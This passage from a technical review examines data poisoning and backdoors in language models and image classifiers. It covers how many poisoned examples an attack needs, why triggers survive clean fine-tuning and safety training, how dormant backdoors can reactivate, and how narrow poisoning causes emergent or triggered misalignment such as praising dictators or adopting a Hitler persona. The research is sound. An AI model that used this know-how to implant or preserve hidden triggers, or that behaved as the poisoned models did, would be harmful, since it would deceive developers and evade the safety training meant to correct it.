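In most of these comparisons, the model grew along with the data. Larger models learn more from each example, which, as Souly and colleagues acknowledge, could have masked any weakening of the backdoor by the extra clean data. The 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models provide a cleaner test, because each size was trained on three datasets whose sizes spanned a factor of four. If the required number of poisoned examples were proportional to n, it would have risen fourfold, more than the results allow. A doubling, as √n would predict,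 could have gone unnoticed in the end results.

The group also tested a different behaviour, switching from English to German, on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed its training from a saved midpoint and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also started from three points in Pythia's training, the latest after about four times as much clean data as the earliest. When trained at the same learning rate, all three models learned the backdoor within four fully poisoned batches.

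In one exception to the rule that only the count matters, the model needed more poisoned examples when they were packed more densely into each batch. Souly and colleagues suggest that learning the backdoor takes a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data. Packing more poisoned examples into one batch doesn't add steps, which may also explain Li and Liu's result on digits.

### Fine-tuning

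Souly and colleagues then poisoned the data for fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a language model into an assistant. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

This result does not rule out that the fraction matters, because exactly half of the harmful requests were poisoned in every run. For every poisoned request, the group added one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. The test shows that unrelated data do not dilute the backdoor, but not whether additional refusals would.

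A second experiment avoids this problem. The group fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German when an English question contained the trigger, and all the clean examples were ordinary English questions with English answers. Whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, the attack success rate passed 80% once between 50 and 90 of them were poisoned. In the largest dataset, that is less than 0.1% of the examples.

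The learning rate mattered more than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 examples, reducing GPT-3.5-turbo's learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. This fits the idea that each poisoned example strengthens the model's response to the trigger by an amount that depends on the learning rate, although the number needed rose only 4.5-fold, not 16-fold.

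Souly and colleagues also searched automatically for formulas that fit the results. In the formula they found for the Llama runs, the required number of poisoned examples grows extremely slowly, like ln(ln n). By this formula, 80% success takes about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. The best formula for Pythia did not contain n. The researchers warn that many other formulas would fit equally well in the range they tested, so these formulas shouldn't be used to predict results for much larger datasets.

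*SilentCall* (2026) repeated the comparison with a different behaviour, hidden tool calls by AI agents, which are models that can operate other software. It varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately across 161 fine-tuning runs on the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B. A run counted as successful if the attack worked at least 90% of the time. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when 750 made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Grouped by poisoned fraction, the runs showed no steady trend in success.

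The clean data in *SilentCall* varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples, so the experiment is a better test of whether a high fraction of poisoned examples is enough than of whether a very low one is. The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the behaviour, the model, the training settings and the standard for success, and the experiment shows that it isn't always 250. Clean examples still mattered because they kept the backdoor conditional on the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered them, the behaviour was no longer hidden.

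### Clean training after the poisoning

A model needs a certain number of poisoned examples to learn a backdoor, but later clean data can weaken it. Souly and colleagues continued training poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and attack success fell slowly. Among models that started near 100%, it fell at different speeds depending on how the poisoned examples had been arranged. In one run with only five poisoned batches near the end of Pythia's original schedule, attack success declined roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. The model also became better at ignoring strings that resembled the trigger, which makes the backdoor harder to find by accident.

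The order of the data had a larger effect in fine-tuning. When the group put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's training, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced attack success to nearly zero. Poisoning at the end worked well with 100 or more examples at a constant learning rate, but much less well when the learning rate fell towards zero during training. Twenty poisoned examples were enough at the start but not at the end. The group has no firm explanation, but suggests that clean fine-tuning may change the weights in a way that makes the backdoor harder to learn.

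Training aimed directly at the unwanted behaviour was more effective. In GPT-3.5-turbo models with the German backdoor, training on about 100 German questions with English answers reduced attack success to below 30%. In Pythia, similar training on 2,000 examples reduced it almost to zero. So an attack that needs a constant number of examples under random mixing may still fail if enough clean or corrective training follows.

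### Model size and the remaining role of the fraction

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that model size matters. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, so the models they compared had the same number and fraction of poisoned documents. The attack succeeded more often in larger models. But they measured success after further training on clean data, so larger models may have kept the backdoor better, rather than needing fewer examples to learn it. When they lowered the poisoning fraction, they kept the total amount of text the same, so the number of poisoned documents fell too, and those runs do not separate number from fraction.

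Seddik and Seddik present their theory of feature learning as a mechanism consistent with the near-constant count. But ρ fell by a factor of 22 between the standard datasets for the smallest and largest models, so under their ρ^(−1/4) law the trigger would still have to be about 2.2 times as long, and a text trigger does not get longer when the dataset grows. Their model also minimises the expected loss over the poisoned distribution, as if there were unlimited data, so its formulas can include only ρ, not a count. Explaining a constant count therefore takes something more than feature learning, such as a trigger direction that clean data leave almost unused.

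The fraction does matter for a different kind of harm, which is worse predictions on clean text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this harm in language models trained on partly corrupted text, without testing any trigger. The relative increase in perplexity followed a power of the corrupted fraction ρ, with an exponent that depended on model size and training time. In simple smooth models, the exponent should be 2, because clean and corrupted examples affect the same weights. The weights shift in proportion to ρ, and near its minimum the clean loss rises with the square of the shift. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, which Halder and colleagues attribute to rare, extreme values in the data or in the curvature of the loss. Extra clean data pull shared weights back towards their original values, but not weights that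 only the trigger uses.

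## Why does a learned trigger survive further training?

Most models continue training after the last poisoned example. A developer may fine-tune a pretrained model on carefully checked examples and then train it to be helpful and safe, without ever showing it the trigger. The backdoor survives if the trigger relies on weights that the model does not use for clean data, because this later training does not correct them. When the trigger relies on shared weights, later training can strengthen the backdoor or gradually remove it.

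### The zero-gradient argument

Take a linear classifier with score w·x and a trigger η = s·v, where v is a unit vector. The trigger adds s(v·w) to the score of any input. A step of gradient descent on a clean example x changes the weights by

Δw = −δ · ℓ′ · x

where δ is the learning rate and ℓ′ is the slope of the loss with respect to the score. The trigger's contribution to the score therefore changes by

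s(v·Δw) = −δ · ℓ′ · s(v·x)

If v·x is zero for every clean input, as it is for a corner pixel that is always black, this change is zero at every step. The trigger will still add the same amount to the score however long the model trains, even on a new task.

A degenerate direction alone does not guarantee that a trigger survives clean training, because v·x can be constant across clean inputs without being zero. If the corner pixel were always white, for example, its weight would add the same constant to every score, and clean training could change that weight.

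A trigger is easy to learn along a direction v in which clean data vary little, and further training on clean data also weakens it slowly. Suppose this variation has mean zero and variance σ_v² and is unrelated to the labels and the other coordinates. With half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of δ, each step shrinks the trigger's effect, v·w, by a fraction δσ_v² on average. At a learning rate of 0.01 and a variance of 1, the trigger loses half its effect in about 69 steps. At a variance of 0.0001, this takes about 690,000 steps.

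An attack can fail after further training even if the trigger still adds the same amount to the classifier's score. Suppose clean inputs of one class score −2 and the trigger adds 4, so triggered inputs score +2 and get the attacker's label. If further training makes the classifier more confident and the clean scores fall to −5, triggered inputs score −1 and no longer get that label.

### Weight decay, shared features and corrective examples

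Weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − δλ at each step, where δ is the learning rate and λ is the decay setting. Training on clean data restores the weights that clean inputs use, but not a weight that only the trigger uses. If δλ is 0.0001, that weight halves in ln 2/0.0001, or about 6,900 steps. In the example where the trigger adds 4 and needs to add more than 2, the attack would fail after about that many steps, so attack success can drop suddenly even though the weight shrinks steadily. A fine-tuning run with a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay setting of 0.1 would need about 690,000 steps to halve the weight. Weight decay therefore matters more in long pretraining runs than in short fine-tuning.

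Further training can change a backdoor much faster when the backdoor shares features with ordinary tasks. A deep network may detect the trigger with units that also respond to ordinary inputs, or produce the attacker's output through units that it also uses for other answers. Training on a new task then changes the backdoor as a side effect.

Training on triggered inputs with correct outputs supplies the missing gradient. For such an input v·x equals s, so each step changes the trigger's contribution by −δℓ′s². With squared error, a learning rate of 0.01, s = 1 and the other weights fixed, one such example per step halves the error in 69 steps, a hundred times faster than the weight decay above. This is why, in Souly and colleagues' experiments, a small set of corrective examples did more to remove the backdoor than long training on ordinary text. But the defender has to know the trigger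 or find inputs that use the same weights.

### Orthogonal gradients in deep networks

The argument carries over to deep networks, again with gradients in place of inputs. Let G_b be the gradient of the backdoor loss, which is the loss on triggered inputs measured against the attacker's output, and G_c the gradient of the loss on later clean data. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, approximate the effect of one clean training step as:

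change in backdoor loss ≈ −δ G_b·G_c

Clean training strengthens the backdoor when the dot product of the two gradients is positive and erodes it when the product is negative. If the gradients are perpendicular, the product is zero and the backdoor does not change.

The approximation leaves out curvature. *BadCLIP++* (2026), a study of multimodal models, bounds the change by the same product plus ½hδ²|G_c|², where h is an upper bound on the curvature of the backdoor loss, δ is the learning rate and G_c is the clean gradient. This extra term remains even when the gradients are perpendicular, so many clean steps could still erode the backdoor. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps would halve the sum of these terms if the clean gradients stayed the same size. These small effects may have contributed to the slow decline that Souly and colleagues saw in Pythia.

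Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, build a theory on perpendicular gradients. They treat poisoned training as two tasks learned in sequence, the backdoor and then the clean task, because networks fit the backdoor so early. Write θ_b for the weights after the backdoor task and θ_c for the weights after the clean one. Close to θ_b, the network's output is roughly linear in its weights:

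f(x, θ_c) ≈ f(x, θ_b) + ∇f(x, θ_b)·(θ_c − θ_b)

If the change in the weights is perpendicular to the output's gradient at a triggered input, the last term vanishes and the output stays the same. This theorem nearly restates its assumption. Another theorem covers gradients that are only roughly perpendicular. With squared error, the backdoor risk after clean training is at most twice the risk before that training plus twice the average squared change in the output. That change is small when the inner products between clean and backdoor gradients are small.

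The published derivation contains a mistake. Its formula for θ_c requires at least as many clean examples as weights, but clean data would then determine every weight of a linear model and erase the backdoor. The bound on the change in output holds when there are more weights than examples, because gradient descent on squared error then makes the smallest change that fits the clean data.

To test the idea, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 10 epochs on CIFAR-10 data poisoned with a BadNets trigger, then for 100 epochs on clean images alone. Attack success was 100% before and after the clean training, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 91%. The later data came from the same ten classes, so the experiment does not show what happens when a network is later trained on a different task.

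The group also measured the angle between the average clean and backdoor gradients in networks trained on both kinds of data at once. After 100 epochs, it ranged from 43° to 79° across 13 attacks. The group treats about 70° as orthogonal in practice, but at that angle the component of one gradient along the other is still about a third of its length. Because all the angles are below 90°, the first-order formula implies that clean steps should have slightly reinforced these backdoors rather than having no effect on them.

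The other property in the paper's title, linearity, measures how the units most active on triggered inputs respond to small disturbances. The score is 1 if changes in a layer's output are proportional to changes in its input. After 100 epochs, it was 0.99 for BadNets and 0.47 for a network without a backdoor. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues explain that a trigger drives ReLU units far into the range where they pass their input on unchanged, so a single flat boundary can separate triggered inputs from clean ones. A unit that far into this range is also unlikely to switch off after a small change in its weights. In the two-stage experiment, linearity was 0.92 before the clean training and 0.94 after it.

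The separation that protects a backdoor from ordinary clean training can also make it easy to prune. A defence called fine-pruning removes units that clean inputs hardly activate, then fine-tunes the network on clean data. If the backdoor is in those units, pruning removes it even if the defender doesn't know the trigger. The table gives some of the group's results on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Trigger | Gradient angle | Attack success before | Attack success after fine-pruning |
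|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | small patch | 79° | 100% | 2% |
| Lira | faint generated noise | 73° | 100% | 60% |
| SIG | fence-like pattern | 72° | 100% | 79% |
| WaNet | slight warping | 65° | 99% | 2% |
| Instagram | photo filter | 62° | 100% | 1% |
| Reflection | blended reflection | 61° | 99% | 100% |
| Composite | combination of ordinary features | 43° | 94% | 91% |

The group concludes that backdoors with low orthogonality resist removal. BadNets and Composite fit this conclusion well. A trigger made of ordinary features has to use the same units as the clean task, so a defender cannot prune those units without damaging that task. The attacks in between fit poorly, because Lira and SIG survived at angles above 70° while fine-pruning removed WaNet and Instagram at smaller angles. The angle compares averages over a whole batch and the whole network, so it can fail to show how much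 a backdoor shares with the clean task in particular layers.

### Language models after fine-tuning and safety training

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, gave early evidence that backdoors can survive safety training. According to Zhan and colleagues, it found that a model with a backdoor for writing insecure code still responded to the trigger after reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless answers. In one configuration, the model wrote insecure code slightly more often after this training, which may have been noise or a result of greater ability.

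The *Sleeper Agents* team inserted its backdoors after pretraining by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) questioned how realistic this is and poisoned the pretraining data instead. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then trained the models on helpfulness and safety data using supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely than rejected ones.

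After fine-tuning, models poisoned to produce gibberish in response to a trigger still did so on up to 100% of triggered prompts and behaved normally on the others. The effect was still clear when only 0.001% of the tokens, about a million, were poisoned. But Zhang, Rando and colleagues judged the pretrained models only by examples, because their attacks were aimed at conversations. Without a success rate from before fine-tuning, we can't tell how much of the backdoor it removed.

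A trigger meant to make the models comply with harmful requests did not measurably survive. Safety training pairs harmful requests with safe answers, so the later data contained almost everything in the triggered input except the trigger. In the linear example, this is like lowering the clean score from −2 to −5 while the trigger still adds 4, so the triggered score falls from 2 to −1. The models did respond strangely to the trigger, often with incoherent text, so part of the rule may have remained. Zhang, Rando and colleagues acknowledge that the models may also have been too weak to learn the full behaviour in the first place.

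Hu and colleagues measured how often a trigger led to a harmful command after each stage of later training. In their largest model, with 0.1% of the pretraining tokens poisoned, an ordinary-looking trigger string had an attack success rate of 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The rates for a rare string inserted into the prompt were 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%.

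A prompt counts as a success in these rates if the model issued the command at least once in 32 tries. If every prompt had the same chance of success on each try, a 92% rate would require a chance of only about 7.6%. The figures show that the backdoor persisted, but not that it worked reliably on a single attempt.

### When clean fine-tuning removes most of a backdoor

Zhan and colleagues found that triggers lost much more of their effect in models that write software. They implanted a backdoor using 2,345 poisoned examples, which contained the trigger, and the same number of matching examples without it. They then fine-tuned the models for 3,000 steps on successful solutions to other programming tasks, followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning. None of this later training contained the trigger.

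The component of the clean gradient G_c along the backdoor gradient G_b, measured before the fine-tuning, is C = G_b·G_c/|G_b|. When C is negative, a training step on clean data raises the backdoor loss.

| Parameters | C before fine-tuning | Attack success before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | −0.121 | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | −0.079 | 100% | 20% | 20% |
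| 30 billion | −0.135 | 100% | 7% | 8% |

The zero-gradient condition failed in all three models. The trigger's absence from later data protects only the part of the rule that depends on the trigger alone. In these experiments, a triggered input was an ordinary programming task with one added comment, and the backdoor had to replace the model's usual command with the attacker's. Fine-tuning makes ordinary commands more likely in such contexts, which makes every other command, including the attacker's, less likely.

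Results from the 30-billion-parameter model also suggest that the backdoor and ordinary tasks share weights. Implanting the backdoor reduced the share of benchmark tasks the model solved from 33.7% to 6.7%, so it had disturbed weights that ordinary tasks depend on. Later clean training was therefore likely to change those weights again.

The backdoors were not weak at the start. Zhan and colleagues define strength as S = −ln L_b, where L_b is the backdoor loss, leaving out a small constant. For the 7-billion-parameter model S was 10.9, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.00002. One might expect such a low loss to protect the backdoor, because its gradient is tiny. Differentiating S shows why it does not:

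change in S per clean step ≈ δ · C · |∇S|

Because the size of the loss cancels out, it does not directly affect how fast S falls when C is negative. A stronger backdoor therefore takes longer to wear away, but it still wears away. Among variants of the 7-billion-parameter model with C close to zero, attack success after fine-tuning ranged from 23% for the weakest backdoors to 95% for the strongest. Among backdoors of similar strength, those with higher C generally survived better. Both comparisons held the other property only roughly constant.

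Reinforcement learning had little effect on the backdoor, perhaps because it adjusts the probabilities of the model's own outputs. Without the trigger, the models never gave the attacker's command in 100 test cases, so training had almost nothing to penalise. In a test with the trigger placed early in the task, the attack's success rate on the 30-billion-parameter model rose from 6% to 12%, but with 100 test inputs this difference could be chance. Zhan and colleagues do not determine the cause.

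Forgetting can also weaken a backdoor when the new task does not compete with its output. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) planted a backdoor in a 1.5-billion-parameter model that classified the sentiment of sentences, then fine-tuned all its weights on mathematics and programming. The later data contained no sentiment examples, and both attack success and accuracy on ordinary sentences fell substantially, to 67% and 81% respectively. The new tasks apparently overwrote features that sentiment classification and the backdoor shared. In the paper's main tests, triggers of the same kind, which the attacker had optimised to last, kept 99% to 100% of their effect. A developer who mixes in old examples to preserve a skill may therefore also preserve a backdoor that depends on it.

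### Gone or only inactive?

Models with very different weights can have the same low attack success rate. The rule is gone if the weight on the trigger is zero, but it is only inactive if the trigger still adds 4 to a clean score of −5, for a total of −1. Harmless training that raised the clean score to −3 would then bring the total to 1 and reactivate the backdoor, even with no triggered examples.

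Retraining can distinguish an inactive trigger from one that has been removed. Researchers train the cleaned model and a model that never had the backdoor on a few triggered examples paired with the attacker's output, then compare the two. In this example, the inactive trigger has to gain only a little more than 1 to work again, whereas a trigger starting from zero has to gain more than 5.

Corrective training can leave most of a learned rule in place. Suppose a small network has one weight d that detects the trigger and another weight u that connects the detector to the output, so the trigger's effect is u·d. Gradient descent in small steps keeps d² − u² constant. If d = 4 and u = 1, the effect is 4. Training the effect down to zero removes the connection (u = 0) but leaves the detector almost intact, with d = √15, or about 3.87. Relearning starts at a speed proportional to d² + u², which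 is now 15. In a new network with both weights at 0.1, this sum is 0.02, so the cleaned network starts to relearn the trigger 750 times as fast as the new one.

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, found a similar split between detecting a trigger and acting on it. They implanted backdoors in Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, with success rates near 100%. Then, acting as a defender who does not know the trigger, they implanted a different backdoor. This alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors across 115 experiments. In some of the other cases, the original trigger now set off the new backdoor's action, so the model still detected the trigger but training had connected it to a different output.

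The group next trained the models to respond harmlessly to the new trigger. In 35 of 40 runs, the original backdoor's success rate fell below 5%, although its trigger had appeared in neither round of training. By the zero-gradient argument, the rate would not have changed if the two backdoors used separate weights, so they evidently shared some. The experimental design made this sharing more likely, because every backdoor made the model output a set phrase saying that it had recognised a trigger. Backdoors from unrelated attackers might share less.

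A model can still recognise a trigger after it stops taking the harmful action. When Huang and colleagues trained three models to acknowledge the new trigger but refuse the action, the models still recognised it every time. That training rewarded recognition, so the result shows only that recognition can be separated from the action. More suggestively, one model's response to the original trigger was harmless again, but a method that estimates which words each layer favours still found traces of the backdoor in its middle layers. The group had calibrated this method partly on backdoor examples, which may have made such traces easier to find, and a trace does not prove that the model would relearn the behaviour quickly.

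Research on unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a model, also suggests that learned content can survive further training. *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* (2026) cites experiments in which apparently unlearned content returned after harmless fine-tuning, and others in which forgetting mostly suppressed content near the output. The paper's own experiments, on traits passed from one model to another, found that an influence can also be stored in the optimiser, the part of the training program that keeps running averages of past gradients. This influence may have no visible effect on the model's outputs at a given moment but still alter the weights in later steps. A developer who starts fine-tuning with a fresh optimiser discards these averages but keeps any influence already in the weights.

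Hu and colleagues observed a backdoor become active through clean training alone. When tested right after pretraining, their models rarely issued the harmful command because they had not yet learned the conversation format in which the trigger was presented. Supervised fine-tuning on clean data taught them the format, and attack success rose.

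## What do models learn from poisoned data beyond the trigger they were shown?

Wang and colleagues' bound on backdoor risk applies only to new inputs from q, the distribution of the poisoned training examples. But a poisoned model may respond to triggers that were not in its training data, or change its answers on topics that the poisoned examples did not cover.

The bound holds because the mixture's density m(x) is at least ρ q(x). If inputs with some other trigger have density q′(x) ≤ K m(x) for every x, the average learning error over q′ is at most K times the error R_m on the mixture. For the original trigger, K is 1/ρ. For a trigger that no training input contains, m(x) is zero wherever q′(x) is positive, so no finite K exists. Two models can then agree on every training input and give opposite answers whenever the new trigger is present.

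### Other triggers in poisoned classifiers

Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, asked whether someone with access to a poisoned classifier, but not to the trigger or the training data, could find a working trigger. They made large changes to test images to mislead a smoothed version of the classifier, which averages its predictions over noisy copies of each image. The changed images often contained dense spots of colour when the classifier was poisoned, but much less often when it was clean. A person then cropped such a spot, or copied its colour, to make a new trigger.

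The table gives attack success rates for ImageNet classifiers. The original trigger was a small square of random colours. The three poisoning methods differ in how they alter the training images.

| Poisoning method | Classes | Original trigger | New trigger | Random crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2 | 92% | 99% | 20% |
| BadNets | 5 | 73% | 89% | 11% |
| Hidden trigger | 2 | 94% | 100% | 15% |
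| Hidden trigger | 5 | 75% | 82% | 14% |
| Clean label | 2 | 90% | 94% | 8% |
| Clean label | 5 | 59% | 68% | 18% |

The new triggers did better than the original in all six cases. The comparison somewhat favours them because, at least for the five-class BadNets classifier, the figure is for the best of several new triggers. On 80 poisoned classifiers from TrojAI, a public collection for testing defences, average success ranged from 82% to 99%, depending on the difficulty of the set.

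Clean classifiers also have weaknesses that a well-chosen patch can exploit, so the result needs a comparison with them. In a user study, five people new to backdoor attacks used the method on TrojAI classifiers. Their triggers worked 97% of the time on poisoned classifiers but only 6% of the time on clean ones, so the poisoning had created most of the weakness.

These results make sense if the classifier has learned a direction rather than a picture of the trigger. In a linear classifier with weights w, any trigger η′ adds w·η′ to the score, so every pattern with a large enough w·η′ works, and some may work better than the original trigger. Suppose the weights on the patch are proportional to η, and the pixel changes in η are spread evenly between −1 and 1. Changing each pixel by 1 or −1, whichever matches the sign of its weight, then adds 1.5 times as much to the score as η does.

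Kernel smoothing also responds to a direction. Take a smoother of width h and two triggers in directions along which clean data do not vary. For an input with trigger η′, the odds of the attacker's answer are roughly

ρ/(1 − ρ) × exp((2η·η′ − s²) / 2h²)

The new trigger affects the model's output only through its dot product with the old trigger, η. With ρ = 1% and s = 4h, the new trigger works once its component along η exceeds about 79% of η's length, whatever else the pattern contains.

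In a deep network, the relevant direction lies in the network's internal features. For the BadNets and hidden-trigger classifiers in the table, Sun and colleagues retrained only the last layer of an existing network, so these classifiers were linear in features that the poisoning did not change. Two patches that look different can shift those features in the same direction. The spots of colour mostly matched colours in the original trigger, which suggests that colour was one such feature. Colour was not the only one. With a black-and-white trigger on pictures of pandas, no distinctive colours appeared, yet two noisy crops succeeded 89% and 83% of the time, compared with 76% for the original trigger. The method covers only patch triggers, not warping or photo filters.

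In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) found internal features that different backdoors share in language models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Five features changed strongly in at least two of three backdoored versions of Qwen3-8B, and the group then tested them on four other backdoors. Suppressing one feature completely stopped a backdoor that made the model refuse ordinary requests. Strengthening another made a model misclassify the sentiment of 89% of sentences that contained no trigger. These results show that a trigger is only one way to activate the attacker's response, although no single feature controlled all the backdoors.

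The range of triggers that work can also be narrow. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) trained a language model on a trigger that cited one section of an internet standard, then tested it on 42 prefixes. The data supported a narrower rule than the researchers had expected, which was that the model would respond to any technical authority followed by a section number. *Lilith* reports that a new trigger works when the model's internal representation of it is well aligned with that of the training trigger. Visible resemblance to the training trigger is therefore a poor guide to whether a new trigger will work, unless one knows which features the model uses.

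### Misbehaviour that spreads to other topics

The response an attacker trains into a model can also spread beyond the training examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad behaviour makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, it sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes. Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 that Betley's group had registered in advance. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites later work that found the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice.

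The misaligned answers can depend on a trigger. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), several of whom worked on the original study, report that GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when the questions contained cues from the coding data. They then mixed the insecure code with harmless conversations. With 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions at most 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 25% when an instruction told it to fill in a code template and answer as a Python string. With 20% insecure code, the rate under that instruction was still 22%. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern, with rates of 43% and 31% under the coding instruction.

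A simple calculation shows how harmless data can confine the behaviour to a trigger. Let a be a shift towards misaligned answers on all inputs, and b an extra shift on inputs that look like the coding data. Fitting the insecure code requires a + b = 1, in suitable units. If there are no other data, the solution that minimises a² + b² is a = b = ½, so ordinary questions get half the shift. Adding harmless conversations requires a = 0, so b must be 1. This removes the misbehaviour from ordinary questions and makes the model rely more on whether an input looks like the coding data. Dubiński and colleagues propose a similar split between an unconditional and a conditional part.

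Another dataset used a topic as the cue. It contained recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. After training on it, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question specified the maritime industry. Complaints of boredom on a road trip produced no misaligned answers, while 8.7% of answers were misaligned when the boredom was on a fishing trip. The mixture formula covers requests for a new fish recipe, since the training data contain many fish recipes, but it does not cover requests for business advice, whether or not they mention the sea.

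The order of training also matters. Training on 10,000 harmless conversations after the insecure code reduced misaligned answers under the coding instruction to 0.41%. That is about ten times the rate without the instruction, but far below the rates for mixed data.

### Responses and triggers that no example contains

In a second paper from 2025, on "weird generalization" and inductive backdoors, Betley and colleagues trained models on data that contained the trigger but only part of a persona, so the models had to fill in the rest from what they already knew. Dubiński and colleagues describe one of the datasets, which combines 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions whose answers match the biography of Adolf Hitler, such as Wagner for his favourite composer. All 90 questions ask for the answer in an unusual format. GPT-4.1 models trained on these data behaved normally unless the prompt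 asked for that format. When it did, they called themselves Hitler 31% of the time when asked their name, and 11% of their answers to the standard questions on misalignment were misaligned.

Mahmoud and colleagues replicated another of the paper's experiments on Qwen3-8B. The training examples paired the year 2027 with Israeli dishes and the years 2024 to 2026 with dishes from other countries. When a question about the world's best intelligence agency was dated 2027, the model favoured Mossad. The five features the group had found in ordinary backdoors did not reliably control this behaviour. Only two features did, and both responded specifically to Hebrew text and content about Israel. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that inductive backdoors work more like a bias towards one subject than a general switch between modes of behaviour.

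The poisoned distribution m determines the best answer to a question about food dated 2027. But m(x) is zero for a question about intelligence agencies, whatever the date, so the best answer is undefined, as it was for triggered cats in the clean-label attack. The same problem arises when the trigger is absent from training. The rules "the year is 2027" and "the year is 2027 or later" fit the food examples equally well but give different results for 2028. More training examples from the same four years would not distinguish the rules, because both have the same risk on m.

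In experiments on inoculation prompting, models have also responded to triggers they never saw in training. In this method, developers add an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable, in the hope that the model will behave well when the instruction is absent. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the Hitler data with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Every test used the original formatting trigger. In nine of ten training runs, the method suppressed the persona when the instruction was absent, but repeating the instruction brought the persona back almost every time. Some instructions that had never appeared in training also brought it back, including one that told the model never to adopt unexpected characters.

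With the inoculation instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never claimed to be Hitler, while others did so up to 90% of the time. The models differed only in their random seeds. Because they had the same training data, the mixture m and its best predictor were also the same, so the difference must have come from how training extrapolated beyond them. With another inoculation instruction, only prompts very close to the original brought the persona back. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) also found surprising triggers after inoculation prompting, so more than one group has observed the effect.

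### Is the model inferring a persona?

One explanation treats the training data as evidence about who wrote them. A language model has learned to imitate many kinds of author, and bad examples make a reckless author more plausible. If the examples are independent, Bayes's rule multiplies the odds of a reckless author by a likelihood ratio for each one. Suppose those odds start at one in a million and each example is twice as likely to come from a reckless author as from a careful one. Twenty examples then make the odds about even. Because an author's character affects answers on every topic, the model's answers also change on topics outside the examples. This explanation also uses a mixture, but of possible authors instead of clean and poisoned examples. Gradient descent does not apply Bayes's rule directly, so the calculation is only a guide.

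The explanation accounts for why the broad misalignment largely disappeared in the original study when the prompts asked for the same insecure code for a security course. A careful author would also supply insecure code to a teacher, so the examples are weak evidence about the author's character. But Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational version still gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the test prompts mentioned a class and a legitimate purpose. The rate for GPT-4o was 0.3%.

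Several groups have looked for the persona inside models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a feature in GPT-4o that responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, and used it to steer the model towards misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found related features in four open-weight models. Strengthening individual features caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and steering in the other direction brought misaligned models close to their original rates of misalignment. The group also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

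Nadaf tested whether such a structure exists before fine-tuning. He had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process the same text after instructions that described the speaker as reckless or as careful, and recorded the differences in its internal activity. The differences for four unrelated topics shared much of the same small set of directions. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding them to the original model's activity produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. However, removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the test does not isolate what makes that behaviour spread.

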